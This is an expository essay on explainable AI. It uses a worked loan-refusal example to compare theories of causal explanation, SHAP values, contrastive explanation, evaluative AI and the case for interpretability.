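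Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, argues that many explanations of the same system are equally legitimate but not equally useful to everyone. In his example of a loan-risk system, a bank teller who enters applications has to know what the input boxes mean and which output to pass on, while an engineer who wants to improve the system has to find the parts worth changing. He also points out that developers choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the training data, but usually not the values of the individual weights.

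A large model's decision can have an enormous number of causes. If a forest of 1,000 trees decides by majority vote and 600 of them vote to refuse Ana a loan, at least 101 of those 600 would have to change their votes for her to get it. By Halpern's 2015 definition, every group of 101 refusing trees is a cause, and there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ such groups. By the earlier versions, each of the 600 trees is a cause on its own. Neither answer would help Ana. The training data have a similar problem. Removing one past loan from a table of 10,000 would rarely change a decision, but removing every default by someone with missed payments might well change it.

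### The cause of the refusal and the cause of default

In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) distinguish why a system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. They think even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble separating the two questions. A model can predict default well without representing its causes, because it can use proxies, which are facts that tend to accompany those causes.

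Missed payments may well be a proxy. Suppose that losing a job makes people miss payments and later default. A missed payment would then be like the barometer reading, helping to predict default without causing it. If a relative had paid Ana's two instalments, her score would have been 8 and she would have got the loan, but she would still have been out of work and just as likely to default. Her missed payments would be a cause of the refusal but not of default. A lender who confused the two might try to reduce defaults by forgiving missed payments, which would not work.

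A factor can also cause an outcome without causing the model's decision. A serious illness may cause a borrower to default, but it cannot cause the model to refuse the loan if nothing on the application form reflects it. Mistakes about causes can endanger people, as with the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk.

The distinction also affects advice to applicants. The lender's rule shows exactly what would happen if the income box on Ana's form contained 50,000, but not what would happen if she took a second job. The extra money might help her pay on time, or the long hours might make her forget an instalment. To predict that effect, she would need to know the rule and something about how income and missed payments affect each other in her life.

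### Whether SHAP values are causes

SHAP divides the gap between Ana's prediction and the average prediction among her features. Features that rise and fall together are a good test of whether each share measures the size of a cause. Suppose the form also has a box for rent, which the lender's scoring rule ignores. Everyone in the comparison group has missed two payments. Half earn 40,000, pay 1,200 a month in rent and score 2, while the other half earn 60,000, pay 1,800 and score 6. The average score is 4. Ana belongs to the first half, so her score is 2 below average.

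Calculating SHAP values requires defining what the model predicts when only some of the features are known. Lundberg and Lee define this as the average prediction for people who share the known features. In this group, anyone who knows Ana's rent can work out her income. Learning either one moves the expected score from 4 to 2, and learning the other then doesn't change it. Averaged over both orders, income and rent each get −1. Rent therefore gets half of the gap, even though the rule never uses it. Changing the rent on her form would not affect her score, so rent is not a cause of it in the interventionist sense.

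The alternative is to fill in the unknown features at random from the whole group, whatever the known ones are. Knowing Ana's rent then leaves the expected score at 4, so income gets −2 and rent gets 0. Lundberg and Lee's practical approximations treat the features as independent, which has much the same effect. These values do reflect interventions on the inputs. If a feature gets a nonzero value, changing that feature would change the output in at least some of the cases tried. But the method also tries combinations that may not exist, such as an income of 60,000 with a rent of 1,200. The lender's rule can handle these, but a forest trained on nothing like them might give arbitrary outputs, which would then affect Ana's explanation.

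Even this second method can miss a but-for cause. Ana would have got the loan if she had missed one fewer payment. But SHAP measures how she differs from her comparison group, and everyone in that group has also missed two payments, so her missed payments get a value of 0.

Carla's case shows another limit. We can compare her with someone who passes both tests, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. Under the rule that refuses anyone who fails either test, whichever feature SHAP adds first moves the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets 0.5. Under a rule that refused only people who failed both tests, the second feature added would move the output instead, and each would again average 0.5. The SHAP values are identical, but to be approved, Carla would have to fix both problems under the first rule and only one under the second.

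*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) similarly argues that an explanation giving each feature a single weight cannot always describe how a decision depends on those features. In its example, someone believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. Hearing that it has three wings would not change their mind, since it might have lost one, but hearing that it has two might suggest a fly. They would accept that it was a spider only if it had both eight legs and no wings.

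SHAP values estimated by random sampling can also vary between runs. Martens and colleagues describe a credit model for which two SHAP runs with different random seeds give different sets of "important" features. The model and the applicant are the same in both runs, so the causes of the decision must be the same too. SHAP values are better understood as averages over many changes to the inputs. They can suggest which features to investigate, but the lender should still change those features and rerun the model before telling Ana why it refused her.

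### Can an explanation of a black box be completely faithful?

The problems with SHAP might just be problems with one method. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, has a more general argument, which is that an explanation of a black box "must be wrong". It goes roughly as follows:

1. An explanation is a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of what the black box does.
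2. If it were completely faithful to what the black box computes, it would equal the black box.
3. In that case, nobody would need the black box, because people could use the explanation instead. The black box would have been interpretable all along.
4. But the black box is not interpretable.

The explanation is therefore not completely faithful and may be inaccurate for some inputs. Rudin does not state the last premise separately, but it is part of what she means by a black box.

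The argument seems sound for an explanation that is supposed to stand in for the whole model, but many explanations are meant to do less. Suppose a lender's forest rejects Ana's application, and the lender tells her that it would have approved her with one fewer missed payment. The lender can check this by changing that number and running the forest again. If the result is an approval, the statement is entirely true, although nobody could use it to replace the forest. Miller quotes Lewis's view that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history, and such information can be true without being complete. Rudin would probably reply that these explanations often leave out too much. She gives the example of a photograph with almost the same areas highlighted in two versions, one supposedly showing why it might contain a husky and the other why it might contain a flute.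 This is a serious objection to that kind of picture, but it does not make the lender's statement about Ana false.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, are not replying to Rudin, but they count even an unmanageably complex account as an explanation. By that standard, a complete record of how a network produced its output could be both an explanation and perfectly faithful. This conflicts with Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong, but mainly because Rudin uses "explanation" to mean something simpler than the model.

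Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that simplified explanations are wrong in places and compare them to scientific models. Engineers use Newton's physics although it fails at very large and very small scales, because they know roughly where it fails. A simplified model of the forest could be useful in the same way to a loan officer who knew which applicants it covered. But this defence depends on knowing where the approximations break down, and Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that researchers generally avoid testing this. An applicant who does not know the limits may be misled.

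Rudin also argues that if an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, so people cannot trust the explanations, and therefore cannot trust the black box either. The first step is weak because the lender can run both the simple model and the forest on Ana's application, and discard the explanation if they disagree about her. The second is weak because people may have other reasons to trust a forest, such as its results on new applicants. Erasmus and colleagues say that accuracy should presumably count towards trustworthiness.

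Rudin's better point is that an explanation can agree with the black box for the wrong reasons, and comparing their outputs will not reveal this. Her example is COMPAS, a secret commercial model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. By her account, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in every dataset Rudin has used, so COMPAS may use those two features in a nonlinear way and not use race at all. If so, race in ProPublica's model is like rent in Ana's SHAP values. Rudin proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

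This would be a sensible change, and we can use interventions to decide when the word "explanation" is justified. Someone with access to COMPAS could keep the other inputs fixed and see whether changing a person's race changes the score. If race is not an input, it is not a direct cause of the score, but it could still be an indirect one. If the police arrest black people more often for the same behaviour, then race affects criminal history, which affects the score. By Lewis's account, race would then be a cause of the score, although some philosophers deny that a cause of a cause is always a cause of the final effect. Nobody could establish this by examining COMPAS alone, because the first link in the chain is in how the police make arrests.

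## Explanation for an observer: Tim Miller's account

Even under the lender's short rule, Ana's refusal has several causes, including her missed payments, her income, the three-point penalty and the cut-off of 4. A letter listing them all would be accurate, but one sentence about the missed payments would probably help her more. Miller's survey, which contains his definition, is mostly about how people select such a short explanation from the many causes. He examined more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He complains that most researchers in explainable AI rely on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is, although the experts who know a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

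Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, looked for signs of this in a reading list researchers had compiled for a workshop. They judged 17 of its papers to be about explainable AI. Eleven of those cited no experimental research on how people explain things, and only one of the 17 derived its method from such research. Fourteen presented something one could test on people, and four reported such a test. The paper that introduced LIME scored zero for its use of social science, although Miller and colleagues praise its experiments with people. They call their survey lightweight, and it doesn't cover research since 2017.

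### Why a list of causes is not yet an explanation

Miller uses "explanation" for two processes and a product. In the cognitive process, someone works out the causes of an event and selects a few of them. The product is the resulting explanation. In the social process, the explainer passes on knowledge until the other person has enough to understand the causes. Psychologists call identifying causes attribution, and Miller insists that it is only part of explaining. If a program displays the whole chain of calculations behind a refusal, Ana can see the causes but still has to select the few that explain it.

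Miller quotes the philosopher N. R. Hanson on a fatal road accident. A physician might give the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defective brake, and a civic planner as tall shrubbery at the turning. All four can be right. Which one explains the death depends on what the listener wanted to know, so investigating the accident further would not settle it.

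Miller adds that attribution is often the easiest part of the problem for AI, because the causes are well understood and accessible in the model. This is true of the lender's rule, but much less true of a neural network, or of Carla's refusal, for which different definitions of causation give different causes. Miller also suggests giving even a readable model, such as a decision tree, a second model only to support explanations, which he accepts may be approximate. Rudin's objections to post-hoc explanation would apply to the second model.

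### Facts and foils

Miller's best-known finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, which they often leave unstated. He takes his terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Zachary Lipton of the transparency taxonomy), who calls what happened the fact and the alternative the questioner has in mind the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

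A foil is an alternative outcome, whereas the but-for test imagines an alternative cause. Suppose Ana asks why the lender refused her when it approved Ben. The foil is Ben's approval. Under Lipton's Difference Condition, the answer must cite a cause of Ana's refusal that has no counterpart in the history of Ben's approval. Ana and Ben both earn 40,000, so her income cannot be the answer, even though she would have got the loan with an income of 50,000. But Ana has missed two payments and Ben only one. Putting Ben's payment record on Ana's form raises her score from 2 to 5, so the missed payments alone explain the difference. Her income is still a cause of her refusal, but the answer leaves it out because Ben has the same income.

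The answer changes with the foil. Like Ana, Dina missed two payments, but she earns 60,000, scores 12 − 6 = 6 and gets a loan. If Ana asks why the lender approved Dina and not her, the answer is income alone. Eli earns 50,000, has missed one payment and scores 7. Ana has two disadvantages compared with him, and removing either would have been enough, so this contrast does not identify a single cause. Lipton says a sensible contrastive question needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories, and Eli's history is less like Ana's than Ben's is.

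This procedure also works on a black box. The lender can copy Ben's details into Ana's application one at a time and run the forest again after each change. Details that don't affect the decision, perhaps his postcode, can be left out of the answer. If no single change leads to an approval, as would have happened with Carla, the lender can try combinations. A forest might use 40 features, but if Ana and Ben differ in only three of them, there are seven combinations to try. This is why Lipton thinks contrastive questions are usually easier to answer than questions about all the causes of an event.

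Miller's imaginary arthropod classifier shows that a contrast narrows the possible explanations, but not always to one. In his simplified table of features, a fly and a beetle differ only in their number of eyes, so the number of eyes must explain why a picture shows one and not the other. A spider and a beetle differ in four features (legs, number of eyes, type of eyes and wings), yet the program cites only the legs. Choosing among the four requires some criterion other than the contrast.

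Some of the evidence for this finding comes from experiments on categories. Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon asked some participants to describe robots and others to explain why the robots belonged to a certain category. Those who described them mentioned more features overall, while those who explained picked out the features that distinguished one category from another. In studies of devices that adapt to their surroundings, Brian Lim and Anind Dey found that people often asked "Why not ...?" These results show that people readily use contrasts, but not that every why-question has one.

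### How people choose among causes

Miller also finds that people select one or two causes and rarely expect a complete list. He reports that a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used in an experiment, can contain more than 20 events and 30 causes. In one version the victim drove home by an unusual route, and in the other he took his normal route but left early. The other causes, including a truck driver on drugs, were the same in both. When asked to complete a sentence beginning "if only", participants were more likely to imagine changing the unusual route in the first version and the early departure in the second.

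People seem to prefer abnormal causes. The space shuttle *Challenger* would not have exploded without oxygen in the atmosphere, but people cite the faulty seals because, unlike oxygen, they are not present at every launch. People also prefer deliberate actions. Denis Hilton and colleagues described an accident on an icy road and varied where the ice came from. Participants rated a person deliberately spraying the road as a better explanation than a person accidentally spilling water, and either as better than a storm.

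A lender could apply people's preference for abnormal causes in its letters. If most applicants earn about 40,000 and hardly any have missed two payments, it would mention Ana's payment record first. Following other preferences would help her less. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues found that when people imagine how a bad outcome could have been avoided, they mostly imagine changing actions that somebody controlled. The missed payments fit this pattern, but Ana can't change them now. If she wants to know what to do next, it may be more useful to mention her income.

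One of the survey's criteria, responsibility, can be expressed as a number. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the cause made the difference by itself. Ana's income and her missed payments each have a responsibility of 1, because *N* is 0 for both. Carla's low income has a responsibility of 1/2, because it would matter by itself only if she had missed fewer payments. In the forest where 600 of 1,000 trees vote against Ana, 100 others would have to switch before any one tree's vote was decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/101. Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado studied a game in which teams won or lost on their combined counts of triangles, and found that this measure was better than a plain but-for test at predicting how people divided responsibility.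 The measure explains why people don't want an explanation that cites a single tree, but it gives no basis for choosing between Ana's income and her missed payments, which have equal responsibility.

Some evidence in Miller's own survey goes against short explanations. Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness (whether the explanation was correct) and completeness (whether it covered all the underlying causes). People who received sound and complete explanations understood the recommender best, though this took them more effort. Sound but incomplete explanations were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification. Selecting one or two causes would produce roughly this kind of explanation. However, the participants were trying to understand a recommender they would use repeatedly, while Ana is trying to understand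 a single refusal.

### Causes and probabilities

In his third finding, Miller claims that people find a cause more satisfying than a statistic, and that the most probable explanation is not always the one they like best. He words this as "probabilities probably don't matter", which overstates it, because he accepts that an explanation should be true or at least likely.

Miller gives the example of a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam. Telling her that most students got about 50% will not satisfy her. Explaining why most students did badly would be better, and explaining what was wrong with her own answers would be better still. Similarly, if the lender tells Ana that it refuses 70% of applicants like her, she still doesn't know why it refuses them. Telling her that the model gave her a 31% chance of repaying only restates the output she wanted explained.

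A statistic can be a good answer to a different question, though. John and Susan Josephson imagine someone drawing a red ball from a bag that holds only red balls. The contents of the bag explain why the person drew a red ball, but not why that ball is red, which is presumably because someone painted it. In the training data of Miller's classifier, almost all the eight-legged animals were labelled "spider". That is a statistic, but it also caused the program to learn what it did. If Ana asks why a missed payment subtracts three points, the default rates among past borrowers may be the explanation she needs.

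The evidence on likelihood only partly supports the slogan. Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall told participants about a woman who had gained weight and was tired and nauseous. Participants preferred the single explanation that she was pregnant to three separate explanations, one for each symptom. But they may simply have thought that three problems at once were unlikely. Tania Lombrozo tested this by telling people how common each disease was. Many still chose the simpler diagnosis when a combination of diseases was more probable, though the preference was weaker. It weakened again when she gave them the probability of the combination directly, so people do take probabilities into account, especially when they don't have to calculate them.

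### Explanation as conversation

Miller's last finding is that explanations are social. He follows Hilton, who points out that someone explains something *to someone*, and that explainers therefore follow the ordinary rules of conversation. In the best-known version of these rules, by the philosopher Paul Grice, speakers should say only what they believe, say no more or less than necessary, be relevant, and be clear.

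In one experiment, Ben Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a report about George, who had assaulted someone at school, and asked them to explain the assault to another person. Some believed the listener already knew about George's character, while others believed the listener knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants chose causes they thought the listener did not know. A lender doing the same would tell a loan officer, who knows the rule, how many payments Ana has missed, and would tell Ana, who knows her own record, how the rule treats missed payments.

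Saying too much can also make people give less weight to the facts that matter. Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about the student, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. In a follow-up study, the effect disappeared after participants learned that the researchers had picked the facts at random. People apparently assume that a speaker mentions things for a reason. If so, a lender who sends Ana a list of 20 SHAP values may lead her to underestimate the two that mattered.

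A conversation also allows follow-up questions. Douglas Walton, who studies argument, proposes that the explainer test the other person's understanding by asking new questions. The lender could ask Ana what would have happened if she had missed one payment and earned 30,000. The correct answer is that she would have scored 3 and been refused, which she could work out only if she understood more than the sentence in her letter. Kim proposes much the same test when she suggests judging interpretability by how well people can predict a model's output.

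### What different observers need

If an explanation depends on the listener's question and on what she already knows, then how interpretable a model is depends on who needs to understand it. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) distinguish six roles and apply them to several cases, including a loan application. One person can have more than one role.

| Role | In the lending example | What this person wants to understand |
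|---|---|---|
| Creator | The model's developers and owner | How to improve the model |
| Operator | Staff who enter applications | Which inputs to give and what the output means |
| Executor | Senior staff who set lending policy | Whether the model leads to good decisions |
| Decision-subject | Ana | Why the lender refused her, and how to challenge or change that |
| Data-subject | Past borrowers in the training data | How their records affect other people |
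| Examiner | A regulator or ombudsman | How the lender reached past decisions, and what would have altered them |

These people's goals can conflict. Ana wants to know how to get a better score, while the lender worries that applicants who know this will game the model. In a clearer example from Martens and colleagues, a card company tells customers that it flagged a payment for being a round amount, which teaches fraudsters to avoid round amounts.

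Examiners have technical requirements that nobody else has. According to Tomsett and colleagues, an explanation produced during an investigation should be identical to the one given at the time of the decision. A lender that uses randomly sampled SHAP values would therefore have to store either each explanation or what it needs to repeat the sampling exactly. It would also have to keep old versions of the model if the examiner wants to try new inputs on them, which could be very expensive for a model that changes continuously.

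In *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, Zhou and Danks (2020) sort people by their goals instead of their roles. Engineers want to change a system and need to know its internal processes. Users want to apply it and need to know what it is for and when it works. "Affectees", such as Ana, can influence only the inputs, if anything, so they need to know which inputs would have made a difference. If a system computes x² − y², an affectee doesn't need to know whether it squares both numbers first or multiplies x + y by x − y.

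This gives a sensible answer to the puzzle about Carla, who failed both of the lender's tests. By Halpern's definition, the cause of her refusal depends on whether the program stopped after checking her income. Zhou and Danks would presumably say that this matters to the engineer but not to Carla, who must fix both problems either way. But then an observer can know everything she needs without knowing the exact cause of the decision, even though Miller's definition requires her to know it.

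### Experiments on people's understanding of models

Most of the studies in Miller's survey are about people explaining accidents, crimes and illnesses to other people. They don't show whether the findings carry over to models, or whether small, visible models are easier to understand, as is commonly assumed.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested 1,000 participants on models that researchers usually consider interpretable. In one task, participants worked out a model's output for a given input. In the other, a "what if" task, they knew the model's original prediction and had to say what it would predict after a small change to the input. Participants made more mistakes as the number of operations needed to run the model rose. The lender's rule takes four operations (two multiplications, a subtraction and a comparison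 with the cut-off), while a score with 1,000 terms takes about 2,000. The "what if" task is closer to Miller's definition, because someone who knows which changes would alter a decision knows a good deal about its cause, while someone can run a model correctly just by doing the arithmetic carefully.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, argue that researchers cannot measure interpretability directly and can only change things that might affect it and observe what people then do. Their experiments varied the number of features and whether participants could see the model's internals. They measured how well participants predicted the model's output, how far they departed from its advice and whether they noticed its errors. Participants who could see the internals of a model with few features were better at predicting its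 output. However, seeing the internals made participants worse at noticing large mistakes, possibly because it gave them too much to look at. A lender that publishes its rule to help staff catch errors should therefore check that they do catch more.

Studies of contrastive explanation have had mixed results. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) is about programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. It reports that contrastive explanations of these programs are significantly shorter than ordinary ones, as Lipton would have predicted. It also describes an experiment on self-driving cars in which Daniel Omeiza and colleagues compared contrastive explanations with plain answers to "why". They found no significant difference in understanding, but people given contrastive explanations were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision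 or near miss. This result is useful, but Miller's account would lead one to expect better understanding first, since he recommends contrast as an aid to it.

In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people supervised a system that steers ships away from collisions, and they generally liked being able to compare its proposed manoeuvre with alternatives. One said the explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. But participants' answers also suggested a higher workload, probably because there was more to read, and the researchers warn that people may have liked the explanations for their novelty.

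Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2025 that contrastive explanations can improve people's decision-making skills if the explanations anticipate their misconceptions. Such an explanation contrasts the right answer with the wrong one the person was likely to give, so the designer has to guess that wrong answer correctly. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) studies this kind of guessing by people and language models. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) questions whether contrastive and selective explanations are valuable in every context, and examines how laypeople's preferences vary between situations and individuals. People can prefer explanations that help them less, so their preferences are weaker evidence of an explanation's value than how well they perform with it.

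### Persuasion, audits and questions without a foil

An explanation that suits the listener perfectly may still mislead her. Miller points out that the explainer may want to create trust while the listener wants to understand. He treats this difference more as an option for designers than as a danger, writing that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better "if we want them to act in some positive way". This fits badly with his own definition of interpretability, because a false explanation of Ana's refusal cannot satisfy it, however convincing it is.

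True explanations can mislead too. Martens and colleagues describe a car manufacturer that blames a crash on poor road conditions and leaves out its vehicle's delayed braking. In another example, a bank tells a woman that she would have got a loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for a smaller amount, but deliberately leaves out that she would also have got it if she were a man. Both explanations are true but incomplete, and Miller says people expect explanations to select one or two causes.

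A dishonest lender can also mislead an applicant through the choice of foil. Suppose a forest counts Ana's postcode against her. If the lender compares her with Ben, who lives on the same street, they share a postcode, so it never comes up. The lender can truthfully say that the missed payments explain the difference between them. Ana would discover the problem only by asking about someone with the same income and payment record in another part of town. It is therefore safer to let the applicant choose the foil, or at least to offer her several.

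Everyday explanation may be the wrong model for an auditor. This is more a limit on Miller's account than a mistake in it, because he surveys explanations of particular events and leaves general relationships mostly to the philosophy of science. A regulator would not learn how a lender's rule works from ten thousand honest letters that each give one cause. Martens and colleagues note that auditors and regulators may require rigorous documentation, which conflicts with the simplicity that end-users want. Auditors still use contrasts. A regulator might ask why the lender refuses 40% of applicants in one district and 20% in another, but she would want every cause of that difference, including the ordinary ones that people leave out of everyday explanations.

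The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber object to the claim that every why-question has a foil. They distinguish four kinds of question, which for Ana would be:

- Plain fact: why did the lender refuse her?
- Contrast between properties: why did it refuse her instead of approving her?
- Contrast between objects: why did it refuse her when it approved Ben?
- Contrast over time: why did it refuse her this year when it approved her last year?

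In their view, people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them. They ask plain-fact questions out of curiosity about how something fits into the world, and a good answer traces an unbroken chain of causes. Miller reports that most authors disagree and assume that plain-fact questions also have a hidden foil. One could always say that this foil is "not refusing her", but Lipton showed that answering this version means giving all the causes, so the contrast no longer makes the task easier.

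Miller suggests using the normal case as the foil when the questioner does not supply one. SHAP already does something similar by comparing Ana with the average applicant, and it can give her both causes even if she did not want both. Van Bouwel and Weber seem right that some people want the whole chain of causes. A refused applicant rarely does, since she usually applied hoping to get the loan.

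### Evaluative AI: evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller later came to doubt the usual approach, in which a system recommends a decision and then explains it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposes evaluative AI, which gives people evidence for and against the options they are considering and need not recommend one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls the older approach "recommend and defend". A loan officer using that approach would see "refuse" and a list of reasons. With evaluative AI, she might start with the hypothesis that Ana will repay, ask for the evidence for and against it, and then do the same for the hypothesis that Ana will default.

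Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system using the weight of evidence, a standard statistical measure. For a piece of evidence *e* and a hypothesis *h*, it is

weight = log [P(e given h) / P(e given not h)].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 30% of borrowers who default had missed two payments when they applied, compared with 10% of those who repay. The ratio is 3, and its base-2 logarithm gives a weight of about 1.6 in favour of default. Suppose 20% of defaulters and 40% of repayers have incomes like Ana's. That ratio is 0.5 and the weight is −1, so her income is evidence against default. If the two facts are independent within each group, the weights add up to about 0.6, which multiplies the odds of default by 1.5. If 5 in every 100 loans end in default, Ana's risk rises from 5% to about 7%. The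 officer can see that the evidence supports default overall, but that Ana will probably still repay.

In experiments with people, this approach led to more accurate decisions than either a recommendation with an explanation or an explanation alone. Participants also relied less on the system. The one drawback Le and colleagues report is that under-reliance, where people disregard the system when it is right, was slightly higher than with the recommendations. The method gives people probabilities in a disguised form, which conflicts slightly with the slogan that probabilities don't matter. But the officer is making a prediction, whereas Ana wants an explanation of something that has already happened.

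If an evaluative AI system makes no recommendation, the officer has no recommended refusal whose cause she must understand. But each weight is still an output, and so a "decision" in Miller's broad sense. If a neural network produces the weights, she may have no idea why Ana's income counts as evidence against default.

The approach also takes more effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* acknowledges that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation. It suggests evaluative AI for experts who have time to explore the options and are accountable for the result. Miller accepts that recommendations may remain the better choice for large numbers of decisions, and that explainable AI still has uses in regulation and scientific discovery. A lender that processes thousands of applications a day might use evaluative AI for the few that reach a loan officer. If the program refuses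 Ana automatically, no officer weighs the evidence, and she will still need an explanation.

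## Knowing what is predicted and knowing why

Ana wants to know why the lender refused her, but the lender's finance department needs only the model's predictions. It has to set money aside for bad loans, and the amount depends on how many borrowers will default, whatever their reasons. In the chapter *Importance of Interpretability*, from earlier editions of his textbook, Molnar asks whether readers just want to know what a model predicts, such as the probability that a customer will leave, or also want to know why and would "possibly pay for the interpretability with a drop in predictive performance". The drop is only a possibility, because wanting a reason does not by itself make a model less accurate.

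The third edition (2025) has a new chapter, *Goals of Interpretability*, which starts from what people want to do with a model: improve it, justify it to others, or learn something from it. In one of Molnar's examples, interpretability helped accuracy instead of reducing it. He entered a competition to predict water supply, found that snow in the surrounding mountains was the most important feature, and looked for better snow data, which helped improve his predictions. Starting from goals also makes it easier to see that "why" can mean different things. A marketing team that knows which customers will probably leave can hardly design a campaign without knowing why they leave, and the model's reasons for predicting it are only a clue to that.

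### What-, how- and why-questions

Miller sorts explanatory questions into three classes, based on Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation". Each class needs a different kind of reasoning.

| Question | Reasoning | In the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Associative: infer unobserved events from observed ones | Given her record, will Ana default? |
| How? | Interventionist: simulate a change and see whether the event still happens | Would the program still refuse Ana with a cut-off of 2? |
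| Why? | Counterfactual: undo something that happened and simulate a different cause | Would the lender have refused Ana if she had missed only one payment? |

A prediction answers a what-question, since the model infers something nobody has observed yet from the facts on Ana's form. Miller considers why-questions the hardest because they require people to imagine events that did not happen and also to use the other two kinds of reasoning.

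This ranking fits questions about the world better than questions about a model. Anyone who can rerun the lender's program can answer the table's why-question almost as easily as its how-question. It is much harder to work out whether Ana would have repaid the loan if she had kept her job.

### Aims that nobody has written down

Molnar takes much of his case for wanting more than a correct prediction from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They trace the need for interpretability to "incompleteness" in the formal statement of a problem. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

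1. A measure such as accuracy covers only the aims that developers have put into formal terms, for example by adding a column that records who repaid.
2. People often have other aims that they cannot put fully into such terms. A lender may want to avoid discrimination but be unable to list everything that could make a credit score discriminatory.
3. A model can therefore do well on the measure and fail at one of the other aims, and the measure will not show this.
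4. If people can see the model's reasoning, they can check whether it is sound with respect to those aims.

They conclude that explanations are one way to make the gaps visible. The first three steps of the argument are hard to dispute. The fourth assumes that the explanation is faithful and that the person reading it would recognise a fault, and neither is certain. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a model's internals were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

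Doshi-Velez and Kim, like Krishnan, think that researchers can pursue a goal such as fairness directly once they have defined it, and they say that this is how research on fairness and privacy grew. But a definition can leave out biases that nobody expected. For example, word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) picked up gender bias from the data, perhaps without anyone intending it, and people discovered it only afterwards.

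Other gaps don't involve discrimination. A clinical system might choose treatments that control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will take them. Developers might also know how to measure two aims, such as privacy and accurate prediction, but not how much of one they would have to give up for the other. Doshi-Velez and Kim count this as incompleteness too, because people may have to decide the balance case by case.

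Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which people can measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of an estimate of a missile's location. The estimate may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how far off it is likely to be and take that into account. A lender faces uncertainty if its records contain only 100 borrowers with two missed payments, 30 of whom defaulted. The true default rate for such borrowers could easily be anywhere from about 21% to 39%. With 10,000 such borrowers and the same share of defaults, the range would narrow to about 29% to 31%. The lender faces incompleteness if its model uses postcodes in a way that disadvantages an ethnic group and nobody has thought to check for this. A margin of error would not account for that problem, and data on more borrowers would only help the model learn the same pattern more precisely.

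### When the prediction is enough

Doshi-Velez and Kim think people can do without an explanation in two situations: when mistakes have no serious consequences, and when people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use thoroughly enough to trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples include serving advertisements, sorting post by postal code and avoiding collisions between aircraft. A mistake in avoiding aircraft collisions could kill hundreds of people, so high stakes alone do not create a need for explanations.

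Either situation can change. Molnar imagines someone who predicts his friends' next holiday destinations for fun and is slightly embarrassed when he is wrong. If he turns the project into a business, mistakes start to cost money, and the model may work worse for some people because of a learned racial bias. Long experience with a system can also go out of date. Google Flu Trends predicted flu outbreaks from internet searches, and Molnar reports that it missed many of them after search patterns changed.

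Molnar also describes a situation where people might not want explanations. Suppose applicants learn that having more than two credit cards lowers their score. Someone with three can cancel one, get the loan and then take out a new card, without becoming any more likely to repay. This works because the number of cards is only a proxy for whatever makes people default. If enough applicants did it, the lender's model would become less accurate. That loss of accuracy would come from telling applicants the reasons, not from using a model that the lender's own staff can understand.

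### The pneumonia model

The standard example of a successful prediction made for a dangerous reason comes from a mid-1990s medical project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project aimed to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a linear score into a probability. The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression.

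Their reason came from a less accurate model made of readable rules. One rule gave pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than the general population. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. Without it, they would have been at much higher risk. A hospital that relied on the rule when choosing whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that had lowered their risk.

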